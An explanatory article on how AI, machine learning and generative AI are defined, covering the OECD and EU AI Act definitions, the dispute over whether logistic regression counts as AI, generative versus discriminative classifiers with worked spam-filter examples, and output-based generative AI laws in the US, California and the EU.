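# How generative AI, large language models and agentic AI are defined and told apart

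## Artificial intelligence, machine learning and neural networks

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work people ordinarily do by thinking, such as recognizing a face, translating a letter or filtering junk mail. The term also refers to the machines. Historians usually date the field to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and its techniques have changed a great deal since then. Legislatures, universities and companies now write rules for narrower groups of AI tools, which they label generative AI, large language models or agentic AI, and which rule applies to a tool often depends on its label. Definitions of these labels use the older terms machine learning, neural network, model and system.

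No one has drawn a sharp boundary around AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, began work on a definition in 2018. Its explainer on the definition, *What is AI?*, describes a continuum of features with no clear dividing line. For instance, software that reads printed letters off a scanned page uses textbook AI methods, but most people no longer think of it as AI.

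### Hand-written rules and learned ones

For decades, much of AI relied on knowledge that people entered by hand, an approach usually called symbolic or knowledge-based AI. In early expert systems for medical diagnosis, developers wrote down what a range of doctors knew as facts and rules, and the program chained the rules together to get from a patient's symptoms to a conclusion. Such programs are AI even though they learn nothing from data. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is another example of this approach. Engineers gave it the rules of chess, and its good moves came largely from reasoning ahead about how a game might go.

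In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples instead of following one written by a programmer. The developer chooses a kind of formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure tunes those numbers until the formula fits the examples. This tuning is called training. A spam filter is the example given in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which address the scope of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. People label e-mails as spam or not spam, and the system learns patterns from them and uses those patterns to sort new mail.

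One simple way to build such a filter is logistic regression, which statisticians were using before e-mail existed. Turn each message into a list of numbers, *x*. Then

p(spam | x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here *w* holds one weight for each number in the list, *b* is a constant, and σ maps any total to a number between 0 and 1, which can stand for a probability. Training means finding the *w* and *b* that make the marks in the pile as probable as possible. Suppose the list has only two entries, the number of links and whether the sender is in the address book (1 or 0), and training gives weights of 0.8 and −3 and a constant of −1. A stranger's message with four links scores 0.8 × 4 − 1 = 2.2, which σ turns into a probability of 0.90. The same message from a known contact gets 0.31. After training, the weights stay fixed and the filter applies them to new messages.

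A neural network combines many units of roughly this kind. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the total through a simple curve such as σ, and the outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. Logistic regression amounts to a network with a single unit. Deep learning means neural networks with many layers. A deep network can learn useful features from raw text or pixels, so the developer doesn't have to choose the list *x* by hand, but it typically needs a great deal of data. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, write that machine learning became dominant especially after 2012, when researchers built AlexNet, a deep network for recognizing images.

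Deep learning is a subset of neural network methods, which are a subset of machine learning, which is a subset of AI. Much machine learning uses no neural network. Decision trees, for example, sort cases through a chain of simple questions. They also make the distinction between machine learning and symbolic AI less clear, because a program learns the tree from data, but the result is a set of logical rules that a person can read.

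Training methods differ in where the feedback comes from. The spam filter uses supervised learning, in which every example comes with the right answer. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in data without being given answers. The Commission's example is a drug-discovery system that groups chemical compounds and predicts new treatments from their similarity to existing drugs. In self-supervised learning, which the Commission classes as unsupervised, part of the data is hidden and serves as the answer. An image system can learn to recognize objects by predicting missing pixels, and language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a reward signal, and a robot arm can learn to grasp objects this way.

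### Models and systems

Engineers distinguish an AI model from an AI system because a trained model needs other software before people can use it. The model is the component that turns an input into an output, and the system is one or more models plus the software, interface and permissions through which people use them. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that originally ran on the model GPT-3.5.

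Rule-makers have defined "AI model" much less carefully than "AI system". Sun and colleagues reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, compared with 43 for "AI model" and its related terms. The OECD described a model in 2022 as a representation of the system's surroundings, and by 2024 as the core component that makes inferences. For today's neural networks, Sun and colleagues propose a test that engineers can apply to each component. The model is the trained parameters and their architecture. A retrieval database, or the standing instructions that a company puts at the start of every conversation, belongs to the system, however strongly it affects the answers.

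The Act makes the same distinction in Recital 97, which, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, treats a model as an essential part of an AI system. The model becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. This distinction can decide who is liable. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because parts of the app outside the model had led it to produce the material.

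### The OECD definition and Article 3(1)

The OECD defined "AI system" rather than "AI" because it considered a system a more tangible subject for policy. Member countries approved a revised definition in November 2023, and the OECD (2024) explained it in a memorandum the following March. The revision dropped the requirement that humans define the system's objectives, added that the system infers how to produce outputs, and included "content" in the list of outputs.

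Article 3(1) of the AI Act is almost identical, and the borrowing went both ways, since the OECD revised its text with the draft Act in view. One difference is easy to miss. For the OECD, autonomy and adaptiveness come in a separate sentence, as ways in which AI systems vary. The Act folds both into the definition itself. The Commission breaks the article into seven elements:

1. An AI system is a "machine-based system". Any hardware and software will do, including quantum computers.
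2. Its makers designed it to work "with varying levels of autonomy", which the Commission reads as a low bar.
3. It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because of the "may", a system that stops learning on the day of its release still qualifies.
4. It has "explicit or implicit objectives". A developer can write the goal into the code, as a cost to minimize for example, or the goal can arise from the training data.
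5. It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".
6. The outputs are things like "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions".
7. Those outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments". Moving a robot arm counts, and so does changing a flow of data.

A payroll program would meet most of the criteria on this list. It runs on a machine, works through the month's salaries without anyone guiding each step, has a goal and changes bank balances. The fifth element, the ability to infer, excludes it. "Infer" is an awkward word for a legal definition because machine-learning engineers use "inference" for running a finished model on new input, as a spam filter does with every message. Both the OECD and the Commission extend the word to the building phase, in which a system derives a model from data. The payroll program does not infer in this sense, because programmers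 wrote all its rules.

### What the Commission counts as AI and what it leaves out

The Commission counts two families of technique as satisfying the fifth element. The first is machine learning, including deep learning and all the kinds of training above. The second is the hand-written tradition, which the Commission calls logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and under which it lists expert systems, knowledge bases, symbolic reasoning, and search and optimization methods. The Commission then names four groups of software that fall outside the definition.

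| Group left out | One of the Commission's examples | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Basic data processing | A database query for customers who bought a certain product last month | Fixed human instructions, with no learning, reasoning or modeling |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that searches ahead by the minimax method | Predefined rules, with no learning from data |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average | A basic statistical rule performs as well |
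| Improving mathematical optimization | A learned shortcut for the cloud calculations in a weather simulation | It speeds up an established method |

The Commission's exclusion of the chess program is hard to reconcile with what it counts as AI. The program uses minimax, which means choosing the move whose worst outcome is least bad, assuming the opponent always finds the strongest reply. Deep Blue searched ahead in this way, and the OECD uses it in its explainer to illustrate how a hand-built AI system can reason. So two bodies with nearly the same definition classify very similar programs differently. The Commission's own list of AI techniques includes search, and a medical expert system does not learn from data any more than a minimax program does. The Commission's concern that heuristic programs may lack adaptability and generalization would also apply to many expert systems.

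The third group raises a different problem, because the Commission accepts that these predictors may technically count as machine learning but excludes them for their performance. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, called this a strange reason to put a technique out of scope. The practical harm may be small, since the examples are all plain averages. But the Commission's position implies that some machine learning is not AI, contrary to the usual textbook definition.

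### The sentence about regression

The fourth group has caused the most trouble because one sentence in paragraph 42 of the guidelines mentions linear and logistic regression. Linear regression predicts a quantity, such as a price, from a weighted sum. Logistic regression predicts the probability of a class, as in the spam filter above, and is one of the first classification models students learn. If logistic regression falls outside the definition, so does much of the ordinary decision-making software in banks.

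Paragraph 42 excludes systems used to improve mathematical optimization, or to speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Read literally, the exclusion covers the system that speeds up the regression, not the regression itself. Paragraph 45 adds a second condition, that the system's automatic adjustments must aim at computational performance rather than at changing its decision-making model. Even then, the Commission writes only that such systems "may be excluded". A logistic regression that scores loan applicants meets neither condition, because it doesn't accelerate another method and fitting it to data sets the weights it uses to decide.

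The trouble comes from the next sentence, where the Commission explains that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and adds that many years of settled use may be a sign of this. If "those models" are regression models, the Commission meant to exclude all regression. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported it that way when the first version came out in February 2025. Banks had been seeking such an exclusion, according to MLex's *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act*. ICCL took the opposite view of the same version, that regression is out of scope only in the context of optimization. It also pointed out that under Recital 12 of the Act, the capacity to infer is what takes a system beyond basic data processing, so a model that can infer cannot be doing only basic data processing.

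*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) makes a technical argument that supports the same conclusion as ICCL's. It notes that fitting a regression is an optimization, since it minimizes a measure of error, but so is fitting any other machine-learning model. If that were enough for exclusion, deep learning would be excluded too. Regression models also do not, in general, improve or accelerate optimization methods.

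The narrow reading seems the better one. The examples that follow in the guidelines are all narrow helpers, such as learned components inside physics simulations or in a satellite network's bandwidth planning. Under the wholesale reading, the Commission's own example of a spam filter would also be AI or not depending on whether its developer had used logistic regression, which would be odd. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the point. In a chart note in a November 2025 newsletter, the European Central Bank's (ECB) banking supervisors wrote that there was "no clarity yet" on whether logistic regression is AI under the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) repeat Article 3(1) and refer readers back to the 2025 guidelines. The consultancy iason reports that the ECB has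 proposed clarifying that regression models for credit scoring should generally not count as *high-risk* AI, which would be unnecessary if they plainly weren't AI.

The question has financial consequences for credit scoring, because the Act lists it among the high-risk uses. For cases like this, Poretschkin and Naeven developed a five-level scale based on how much of a system's logic comes from data. At level 0, people specify all the logic. At level 1, data are used to set the numbers in a formula whose form is fixed, as in plain logistic regression. At level 2, data are used to select among ready-made alternatives, at level 3 to shape the structure itself, as with decision trees, and at level 4 to derive the features too, as in deep networks. The wholesale exclusion would put the legal threshold above level 1, while on the other reading level 1 may be enough to meet it.

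They then built two scorecards from the same public data on 150,000 borrowers, both ending in a logistic regression. An algorithm chose the first scorecard's variables and cut each one into bands, while people made those choices by hand for the second. The first scored 0.8517 and the second 0.8502, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of good and bad borrowers. The bands were identical for all three counts of earlier late payments. Yet the first scorecard is at level 3 and the second at level 1, so a regulator who excluded plain regression could treat the first as AI and the second as ordinary software. The paper also holds that an analyst who replaces the algorithm's bands destroys the capability to infer. If that capability is the threshold for AI, a bank could take a scorecard outside the definition by doing more of the work by hand.

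### Three questions that the later terms answer

Unlike other disputes over definitions, the regression dispute is entirely about how a system is built. The two scorecards do the same job almost equally well and differ only in how their makers arrived at them. Sun and colleagues sort definitions of AI systems by how a system is built, what it does and how it does it, and they put both the kind of output and the degree of autonomy under "what it does". The terms that policies now use separate output from autonomy, so three questions are more useful here: how people built the system, what it produces and what it is allowed to do.

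Introductions to AI often draw the vocabulary as nested circles, with AI on the outside, then machine learning, neural networks and deep learning, and generative AI or large language models in the middle. This works when each term names a narrower way of building systems, with the small exception of the averaging methods that the Commission excludes from AI, which are still machine learning. The nesting doesn't hold for what systems produce. A deep network can return a label such as "spam" or a photograph, and a program built on hand-written grammar can produce sentences without any learning.

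What a system is allowed to do depends even less on how it is built. Deep Blue chose chess moves without having learned any. A spam filter that marks messages and one that deletes them can use the same model with the same weights and differ only in whether they have permission to delete. The Commission makes the same point about hiring software, whose suggestion of a candidate is a recommendation if a person weighs it and a decision if the employer's software applies it automatically.

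## Generative AI defined by what a model learns

Statisticians called models "generative" long before chatbots existed, using the word to describe the probability that a model learns from its training data. A discriminative model learns p(y|x), the probability of a label *y* given an input *x*. A generative model learns p(x,y), the probability of that input and label occurring together, or p(x) if the data have no labels. This definition concerns how a system was built and places no requirement on its output, so a generative model in this sense may never produce text or images.

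Ng and Jordan's 2001 paper *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* distinguishes two kinds of classifier. A generative classifier learns p(x,y), uses Bayes' rule (a formula for reversing a conditional probability, worked through below) to get p(y|x), and picks the most likely label. A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x) directly, or skips probabilities and learns a map from inputs to labels. Researchers still use the terms this way. For example, *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) defines generative classifiers the same way.

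Lecture slides from Wellesley College illustrate the difference with pictures of cats and dogs. A generative classifier builds one model of cat pictures, including whiskers, ears and eyes, and another of dog pictures, and checks which fits a new picture better. A discriminative classifier only has to separate the two. If the dogs in the training pictures wear collars, it can look for a collar and ignore everything else. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik preferred the discriminative approach. Ng and Jordan quote his advice to "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step".

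### A hundred e-mails

Suppose an office sorts 100 e-mails by hand and records one fact about each, whether it contains the word "prize".

| | Spam | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "prize" | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Does not contain "prize" | 10 | 55 | 65 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

A discriminative model needs one number for each of the first two rows:

p(spam | prize) = 30/35 ≈ 0.86

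p(spam | no prize) = 10/65 ≈ 0.15

These probabilities are enough to classify the e-mails. A filter that junks any message with a probability of being junk above one half will junk every "prize" message and keep the rest. It makes 15 mistakes on these 100 e-mails, the fewest possible for a rule based only on this word.

The two numbers don't show how common "prize" e-mails are, though. Suppose a second office has 200 e-mails, and the word appears in 161 of them. Of those 161, 138 are spam, as are 6 of the other 39. Since 138/161 and 6/39 are again 0.86 and 0.15, the second office gets exactly the same filter. But "prize" appears in 35% of the first office's mail and about 80% of the second's. Producing new e-mails like the first office's requires that 35%, which the filter doesn't contain.

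A generative model keeps all four proportions: 0.30, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.55. This small model covers only two facts about an e-mail, whether it is spam and whether it contains "prize", and it generates both by drawing a random number from 1 to 100. A number from 1 to 30 gives spam with "prize", 31 to 35 gives a legitimate message with "prize", and so on down the table. The same proportions also give the filter, since the probability that a message with "prize" is spam is 0.30/0.35, or 0.86.

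Many generative classifiers store this information in a different order. They record how common each label is, here p(spam) = 0.40, and then what the inputs look like within each label, here p(prize | spam) = 30/40 = 0.75 and p(prize | legitimate) = 5/60 ≈ 0.083. Bayes' rule puts these together:

p(spam | prize) = (0.75 × 0.40) / (0.75 × 0.40 + 0.083 × 0.60) = 0.30/0.35

p(x,y) determines p(y|x), but not the reverse, so a model has more to learn for p(x,y). With one word, it must learn three free numbers for p(x,y) and two for p(y|x). With 1,000 words that may each be present or absent, there are 2^1000 possible messages, and nobody can count how common each one is.

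### Naive Bayes against logistic regression

Generative classifiers therefore need simplifying assumptions. Naive Bayes, the best-known example, treats the words of a message as independent of one another within each label, so p(message | spam) is the product of each word's probability given spam. Mehran Sahami and colleagues applied Bayesian methods to junk e-mail in a 1998 paper, which *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) cites as an example of text classification in use.

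The independence assumption is usually false. Suppose the word "winner" appears in exactly the e-mails that contain "prize". It adds no information, so the probability that a message with both words is spam is still 0.86. Naive Bayes counts the evidence twice. Each word is nine times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, so the odds of spam go from 40:60 to 40 × 9 × 9 : 60, which is 54 to 1, or a probability of 0.98. Logistic regression fits its weights together, so it splits the weight between the two words and gives 0.86.

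Ng and Jordan compared naive Bayes and logistic regression because both compute a weighted sum of the inputs and differ only in how training sets the weights. Given unlimited data, logistic regression approaches the lowest error that any weighted sum can reach, while naive Bayes approaches an error that is at least as high. However, naive Bayes can get close to its final error with far fewer examples. If *n* is the number of inputs, logistic regression needs a number of examples roughly proportional to *n*, while naive Bayes may need only a number proportional to log *n*. This is because naive Bayes estimates each word's frequency separately, by counting, and the chance that any one estimate is badly off shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. Going from a thousand inputs to a million would multiply the number of examples logistic regression needs by a thousand, but would only double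 the number naive Bayes needs.

The log *n* result requires that most of the inputs carry some information about the label, and that few cases lie so close to the borderline that a small error in the counts would change their classification. Under these conditions, naive Bayes should do better on small training sets and logistic regression on large ones. Ng and Jordan tested this on 15 public datasets, eight with continuous measurements and seven with discrete ones, including medical records, handwritten digits and voting records. They averaged the error for each dataset over 1,000 random splits into training and test data. The results, published only as curves, mostly followed the prediction. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mainly where the dataset was too small for its advantage to appear.

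Xue and Titterington, in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"* (2008), concluded from their own experiments and simulations that the two-regime pattern is less reliable than Ng and Jordan had claimed. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues at Amazon ran a much larger test in *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025), repeating the comparison with transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Their 2,835 training runs covered nine text datasets, five kinds of classifier, three network sizes and training sets ranging from 128 examples to all the available data.

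In their 12-layer networks, the generative classifiers did best when data were scarce but lost their lead as data grew, much as Ng and Jordan would have predicted. In one-layer networks, every method did little better than chance on small samples, and only the discriminative classifier kept improving with more data. The best large network on the full data learned by filling in hidden words, which makes it neither a standard discriminative classifier nor a fully generative one. Kasa and colleagues label it "pseudo-generative". The old rule of thumb seems to hold for transformers only when they are large enough, and even then the discriminative method doesn't always do best when data are plentiful.

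### Language models as repeated classification

A language model blurs the distinction further, because it is a classifier at every step and a generative model overall. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, describes a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. The probability of a whole text is a product of next-token probabilities:

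p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In an example from Calvin University course notes, "tell me a joke" has a probability of 0.0001 and "tell me a story" has a probability of 0.0002. Multiplying 0.002 for "tell" as the first word, 0.5 for "me" after "tell", 0.4 for "a" after "tell me", and either 0.25 for "joke" or 0.5 for "story" would give these figures.

Each factor is the answer to a classification problem. The input is the text so far, and the labels are all the tokens in the vocabulary, which number between about 10,000 and 100,000. The network condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, gives every token a score *z*, and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

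p(token v | text so far) = e^(z_v) / Σ_u e^(z_u)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of two tokens this reduces to σ, the curve in logistic regression, applied to the difference between their scores. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) remarks on how closely the training loss resembles the one for labeling images. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) writes the whole training objective as a classification of contexts. The main difference from an ordinary classifier is that a context often has several right answers. "Tell me a" comes before "joke" in some documents and "story" in others, so its label is a set of proportions.

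A language model acts as a classifier whose label at each step is the next token of the text, and that token joins the input for the following step. Multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to these tokens gives p(x), the probability of the whole text. The same loop generates text when each token is drawn from the model's distribution and appended, until the model produces a token that marks the end. A spam filter's labels are not part of the e-mails, so classifying many e-mails doesn't make it generative.

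If training starts by predicting the second token from the first, the model learns how texts continue but not the first factor, p(x₁), which is the probability that a text starts with a given token. This is the same gap as the missing 35% in the e-mail example. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* solves this by adding a marker to the start of every document, so that the model also learns to predict the first real token.

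### Generative models as classifiers

Bayes' rule also lets engineers turn a modern text or image generator into a classifier. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) tests whether classifiers built this way avoid the collar problem, in which a model relies on a clue that happens to appear with the label in training.

For text, they began every training document with a special token for its label, in place of the usual opening marker, and trained an ordinary next-token predictor. To decide whether a new comment is toxic, the program runs the model on it twice, once after the "toxic" token and once after the "not toxic" token, and chooses the label that makes the comment's words more probable. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. The program adds noise to a new picture, has the model estimate that noise under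 each label, and picks the label with the smallest error.

They tested the method on five datasets in which a shortcut learned in training fails on part of the test data. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a person in a photograph has blond hair. Few blond men appear in it, so classifiers tend to use gender as a clue. The "hard" figure for CelebA is the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst. Camelyon consists of tissue slides, with training data from three hospitals and hard test data from a fourth. The table compares the method's percentage correct with that of a discriminative network trained in the standard way.

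| Dataset | Ordinary test, discriminative | Ordinary test, generative | Hard test, discriminative | Hard test, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds) | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (hair color) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

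The generative classifiers did better on all five hard tests. Some of the margins are smaller against discriminative methods designed to resist shortcuts, the best of which reached 68.9 on CelebA and 58.1 on CivilComments. The gain on CivilComments came with a loss of almost 11 points on the ordinary test. The generative classifiers are also slow. The text classifier needs one run per label, and the image classifier needs many runs per label, an amount of computation that Li and colleagues describe as impractically high.

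Another of their experiments complicates the definition. Using a single architecture on CivilComments, they moved the label token from the start of each text to the end. The network learns p(x|y) when the label comes first, and p(x) and then p(y|x) when it comes last. Both p(y) × p(x|y) and p(x) × p(y|x) equal p(x,y), so both networks are generative on the textbook definition. Yet the label-last network scored 35.4% on the hard test, almost the same as a purely discriminative version (35.7%), while the label-first network scored 61.4%. Kasa and colleagues' 2025 paper classes label-last networks as "pseudo-generative", a category that the original pair of definitions lacks.

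Li and colleagues attribute their result to how much a generative classifier has to learn. A discriminative network can stop improving once the shortcut gives it the right answers, whereas a generative one must account for the whole input and so learns the real features too. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, start from the same premise but reach the opposite conclusion, because a network that must account for the whole input also includes the shortcut in its description of the class. In a controlled test, they trained two small networks of nearly equal size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters) on artificial data in which a misleading clue agreed with the label 90% of the time. The discriminative network did better both overall and on its worst group, regardless of the amount of data. The generative network's performance fell to near chance as they added irrelevant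 inputs.

They also used CivilComments, but the two papers' results on it conflict. Among networks with about 120 million parameters, worst-group accuracy was 42% for the discriminative one, 37% with the label first and 54% with the label last. One possible reason for the conflict is how each team chose its final models. Li and colleagues weighted both labels equally, while Kasa and colleagues weighted them by frequency, which favors a model that rarely flags anything. That can't be the whole explanation, since Li and colleagues applied their criterion to the discriminative models as well. Kasa and colleagues' lowest figure, a worst-group accuracy of zero for the smallest label-first network, is weaker evidence than it looks. The network's other scores, 88.6% accuracy and a weighted F1 of 0.833, are what a program would get by calling every comment harmless, so it probably learned almost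 nothing, including any shortcut.

A simpler experiment by Li and colleagues suggests when each side is right. On artificial data, a classic generative method did better than logistic regression on the minority group when the real feature predicted the label very consistently, and worse when that feature was noisier. Neither approach is safer in general, so the evidence doesn't support a policy that assumes generative classifiers are more robust, or less.

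### Applying the test to policy

The statistical definition is attractive because it is precise. Someone who knows what a model was trained to optimize can usually tell whether it is generative without consulting a list of outputs. A legislature wouldn't have to amend the definition when developers began to generate something new, such as protein sequences, because a model that learns the distribution of protein sequences already qualifies.

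The definition still needs careful wording, because generative models can also learn distributions of the form p(y|x). A picture generator learns p(image | caption), and a chatbot answering a question draws from p(reply | prompt). For this reason, Li and colleagues describe the usual way of doing sentiment analysis or code completion with a language model as discriminative. A definition meant to cover chatbots has to limit "discriminative" to cases where *y* is a label from a fixed set. Some image generators also produce samples without calculating their probabilities, so "learns p(x)" has to include learning to draw from p(x).

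A bigger difficulty for a regulator is that the test depends on facts about training that may be invisible from outside. In the e-mail example, a developer who counts words and applies Bayes' rule gets this filter, with *x* equal to 1 if the message contains "prize" and 0 if not:

p(spam | x) = σ(3.50x − 1.70)

A developer who fits a logistic regression to the same 100 e-mails gets the same formula, with the same two numbers. The first filter came from a generative model and the second from a discriminative one, but a regulator who has only the finished formula can't tell which method produced it. With more words the two methods would usually produce different weights, but the weights alone still wouldn't show which method was used. For transformers, the generative and pseudo-generative versions typically differ from standard designs only in where the label goes or which loss the training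 minimizes (Kasa et al., 2025), and a user sees the same "toxic" flag either way.

Asking the developer may not settle the question either, because the meaning of "generative" has changed. *On Discriminative vs. Generative classifiers* (2026), a paper on recognizing actions in video, uses the word for a model that writes out the name of the action as a string of tokens. A company could truthfully call such a product a generative classifier without meaning what Ng and Jordan meant.

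The definition also suits most policy purposes poorly. It counts a naive Bayes junk-mail filter as generative AI, so a rule requiring people to disclose their use of generative AI would apply to anyone whose email uses such a filter. It would exclude a program that assembles fake product reviews from hand-written templates, because that program has learned no distribution. People who worry about fabricated essays or images care about what a system produces, so legal definitions of generative AI tend to be based on output.

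For some narrower questions, what a classifier learned matters even if it only returns a label. Kasa, Kasa and Negi trained 180 text classifiers and ran each one under different computing conditions. In one comparison, switching to a less precise number format changed about 1% of the fully generative classifier's labels and none of the discriminative classifier's. A likely reason is that the generative method adds up a score for every token in the text, so rounding errors can accumulate. Privacy is a more serious concern. In *The Hidden Cost of Modeling P(X)*, Makroo, Gupta and colleagues found that generative text classifiers are more vulnerable than discriminative ones to membership inference, an attack that works out whether a particular person's text was in the training data. A data protection authority examining two spam filters would therefore have a reason to ask how each was built,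 even if both sent the same messages to the junk folder.

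## Generative AI defined by what a system produces

Most laws and workplace rules call AI generative if it produces content, such as text, images, audio or video. By this test a chatbot is generative because it returns prose, but neither of the junk-mail filters in the 100-e-mail example is, because each returns only a label. In its simplest form the test doesn't require knowing how a developer trained the model, so it avoids the main difficulty regulators have with the statistical definition. But it is difficult to decide how much a system must produce, and how new the result must be, before it counts as content.

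### Content as a type of output

The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in 2023 to make clear that it covers generative systems. The revision added "content" to a list of outputs that had included only predictions, recommendations and decisions. The OECD's 2024 memorandum describes content as technically a subset of the other three. A chatbot's essay, for instance, is a long series of next-token predictions. If the OECD is right, the revision named a kind of output that had become common without extending the definition to any new systems.

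The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set federal AI policy until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. It took its definition of AI from a US statute that lists only predictions, recommendations and decisions as outputs, and defined generative AI as a class of AI models that generate synthetic content. These definitions are consistent only if a poem or a picture counts as a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, so the order implicitly relied on the OECD's technical point.

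In its 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system, the European Commission explains the four types of output in the AI Act. A prediction is an estimate of an unknown value from known ones, such as future energy use from meter readings and weather forecasts. Content is new material, including text, images, videos and music. Recommendations and decisions differ in whether a person steps in, as with the hiring software described earlier.

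The Commission writes that the four types differ in their level of human involvement. That separates recommendations from decisions well enough, but it doesn't help with content, since a company can have an employee edit a generated letter or can send it automatically. The Commission also accepts that content is technically a sequence of predictions or decisions, but lists it separately because it is so prevalent in generative systems. One output can therefore belong to two types. A paragraph that hiring software writes in favor of a candidate is both content and a recommendation, so rules on generative AI and on hiring could both apply to it.

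### The wording of the laws

The Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 described generative AI as models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to produce synthetic content, such as images, videos, audio or text. The order also directed the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a generative AI companion to its guide to managing AI risks. That companion, NIST's generative AI profile, repeats the definition, so the wording outlasted the order. The phrase "input data" can mislead, because engineers often use it for what a user gives a finished model. Here it means the data the model learned from, such as the documents used to train a chatbot.

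California's AB 2013 uses nearly the same words but puts "training data" in place of "input data". It covers AI that can generate derived synthetic content that emulates the structure and characteristics of its training data, according to the law firm Pillsbury's note *California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill*. Since January 1, 2026, developers have had to publish documentation of the data they used, including a high-level summary of the datasets. This duty applies to systems released since the start of 2022, according to Public.law's *Civil Code section 3111*. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law. A judge refused to suspend it while the case proceeds, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), and by July the dispute was before a federal appeals court.

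The state's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, uses the same definition but imposes a different duty. Providers must put a hidden mark in images, video and audio that their systems create or alter. The mark gives the provider's name, the system's name and version, and the date and time. The act began to apply on August 2, 2026, and an amending law, SB 1000, took effect on September 30. The amended text, published by the news organization CalMatters (2026), no longer limits the act to systems with more than a million monthly users. The definition covers text but the marking duty does not, so a company whose chatbot writes only prose provides a generative AI system but has nothing to mark.

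Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that generate or manipulate synthetic audio, images, video or text, but it doesn't define generative AI. Providers of these systems must mark the output in a form that software can read and make it possible for people to detect that it is artificial. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat the list of four media as complete and confirm that the duty extends to general-purpose systems and agents that produce such content.

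China's 2023 interim measures and South Korea's AI Basic Act also define generative AI by its output. The Korean act, like the American texts, adds that the output imitates input data.

| Text | Must the output resemble the data? | Media | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Yes, "input data" | Any digital content | Rescinded |
| California AB 2013 | Yes, training data | Text, images, video and audio as examples | In force, under challenge in court |
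| California AI Transparency Act | Yes, training data | The same in the definition, but no duty to mark text | In force, as amended by SB 1000 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | No | Audio, images, video and text only | In force, for older systems since December 2 |

Requiring output to resemble the training data brings back part of the statistical definition, because a system can emulate its training data only if it has learned something about how that data is distributed. The requirement matters for systems that learn without examples. A program that learned to compose tunes by trial and error, rewarded for obeying the rules of harmony, would have no tunes to emulate. It is arguably not generative AI in California, but Article 50(2) would cover it because it produces synthetic audio. The same question arises for a program that writes sentences from a hand-written grammar, because the program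 has no training data but may still count as AI in the EU.

### Why legislators look at outputs

The harms that worry legislators mostly happen when someone sees, hears or reads what a system made. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of the bill, concentrates on sexual deepfakes, scams and election disinformation. In February 2024, students at a California middle school circulated deepfake nude images of 16 eighth-graders. A multinational company lost $25.6 million in Hong Kong after scammers used a deepfake of its chief financial officer to order transfers on a video call. Both harms would have been the same whether the software had learned p(x) or p(y|x).

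Another concern, copying, may explain why California's definitions mention training data. Under AB 2013, a novelist who suspects that a chatbot reproduces her books can get at least a summary of the data used to train it.

The committee contrasts generative AI with "predictive AI", for which its example is Netflix suggesting a show. Its legal definition relies on the distinction between a system that suggests something and one that writes something. The committee also associates predictive AI with small, specific datasets and generative AI with massive ones, but dataset size is a poor guide. The viewing records of all Netflix users are a large dataset, and a hobbyist can train a text generator on the works of one author.

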